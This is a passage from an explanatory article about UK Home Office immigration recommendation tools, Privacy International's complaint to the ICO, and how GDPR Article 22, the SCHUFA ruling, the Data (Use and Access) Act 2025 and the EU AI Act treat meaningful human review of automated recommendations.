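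The different time limits are also hard to interpret. Caseworkers have four times as long to reverse a rejection as to reverse an acceptance, which gives them more opportunity to switch to the tool's output than away from it. But the short limit on acceptances may just be meant to keep cases moving.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer wrong ones, when rejecting took more work. IPIC may have the same effect, but the manuals are not enough to establish this. The software can report which recommendations staff accepted, rejected or put on hold, so the Home Office could calculate the share of each. But a high acceptance rate would be as ambiguous as the one for Claude Code's permission prompts.

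A related tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, came closer to prefilling the answer. It recommended whether a person on immigration bail should keep a GPS ankle tag or switch to a handheld tracker, and it filled in part of the form that recorded the outcome. It also calculated a risk score, called a "harm score", that set the minimum time on the tag.

The Home Office said it stopped using this tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it improved efficiency. But according to Privacy International, a letter the department sent in an individual case in May 2024 referred to a recommendation from an automated support tool. The disclosures do not resolve this contradiction.

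### The complaint and the regulator

In August 2025, Privacy International complained about both tools to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It argued that "design nudges" and unclear guidance encouraged caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that in some cases their checks might be too cursory to count as human review. It also objected that people did not know how the tools used their data.

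The Home Office had given its side a year earlier, during a dispute over the release of documents about IPIC. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's position that IPIC only recommends which cases to work on next, that a person reviews every recommendation, and that the department encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. The department also said that it set no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that IPIC involved no automated decisions or profiling (the automated use of personal data to assess someone). Privacy International replies that the Home Office's own data protection assessment accepts that IPIC involves profiling.

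In that notice, the ICO accepted the Home Office's description and allowed the department to withhold parts of the documents. But the notice concerned freedom of information, which the ICO distinguished from whether the tool complied with data protection law. The ICO did not examine how carefully caseworkers reviewed recommendations.

After the 2025 complaint, Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was investigating. Computer Weekly had asked the Home Office for comment but printed no reply. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* sets out the legal claims and reports no outcome. The 2024 notice therefore remains the regulator's most detailed published statement about IPIC, and it does not decide the complaint's main claim.

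### When the law treats a person as really involved

Privacy International relies on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own version of the law after leaving the EU. With some exceptions, Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. European regulators have advised that a token human step doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data.

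The EU's highest court took a similar approach in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank used the score when it refused to lend to that person. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. An agency can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a person at another organisation gives the final answer. UK courts may consider this ruling but don't have to follow it.

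The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Applying this test includes considering how far profiling led to the decision. The Act also allows more solely automated decisions, as long as people can learn about the decision, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

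Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. High-risk systems include many AI tools that help authorities examine visa, asylum and residence applications. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but a new law has postponed the high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as visa processing, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act does not bind the Home Office or IRCC in their domestic casework. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a tool like IPIC might fall outside Article 14 even in an EU country.

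None of these laws sets a minimum review time or a rate at which reviewers should disagree with the machine. A court would have to judge from the evidence whether caseworkers had really considered a case. The IPIC log would contain caseworkers' reasons for rejecting recommendations, but not for accepting them.
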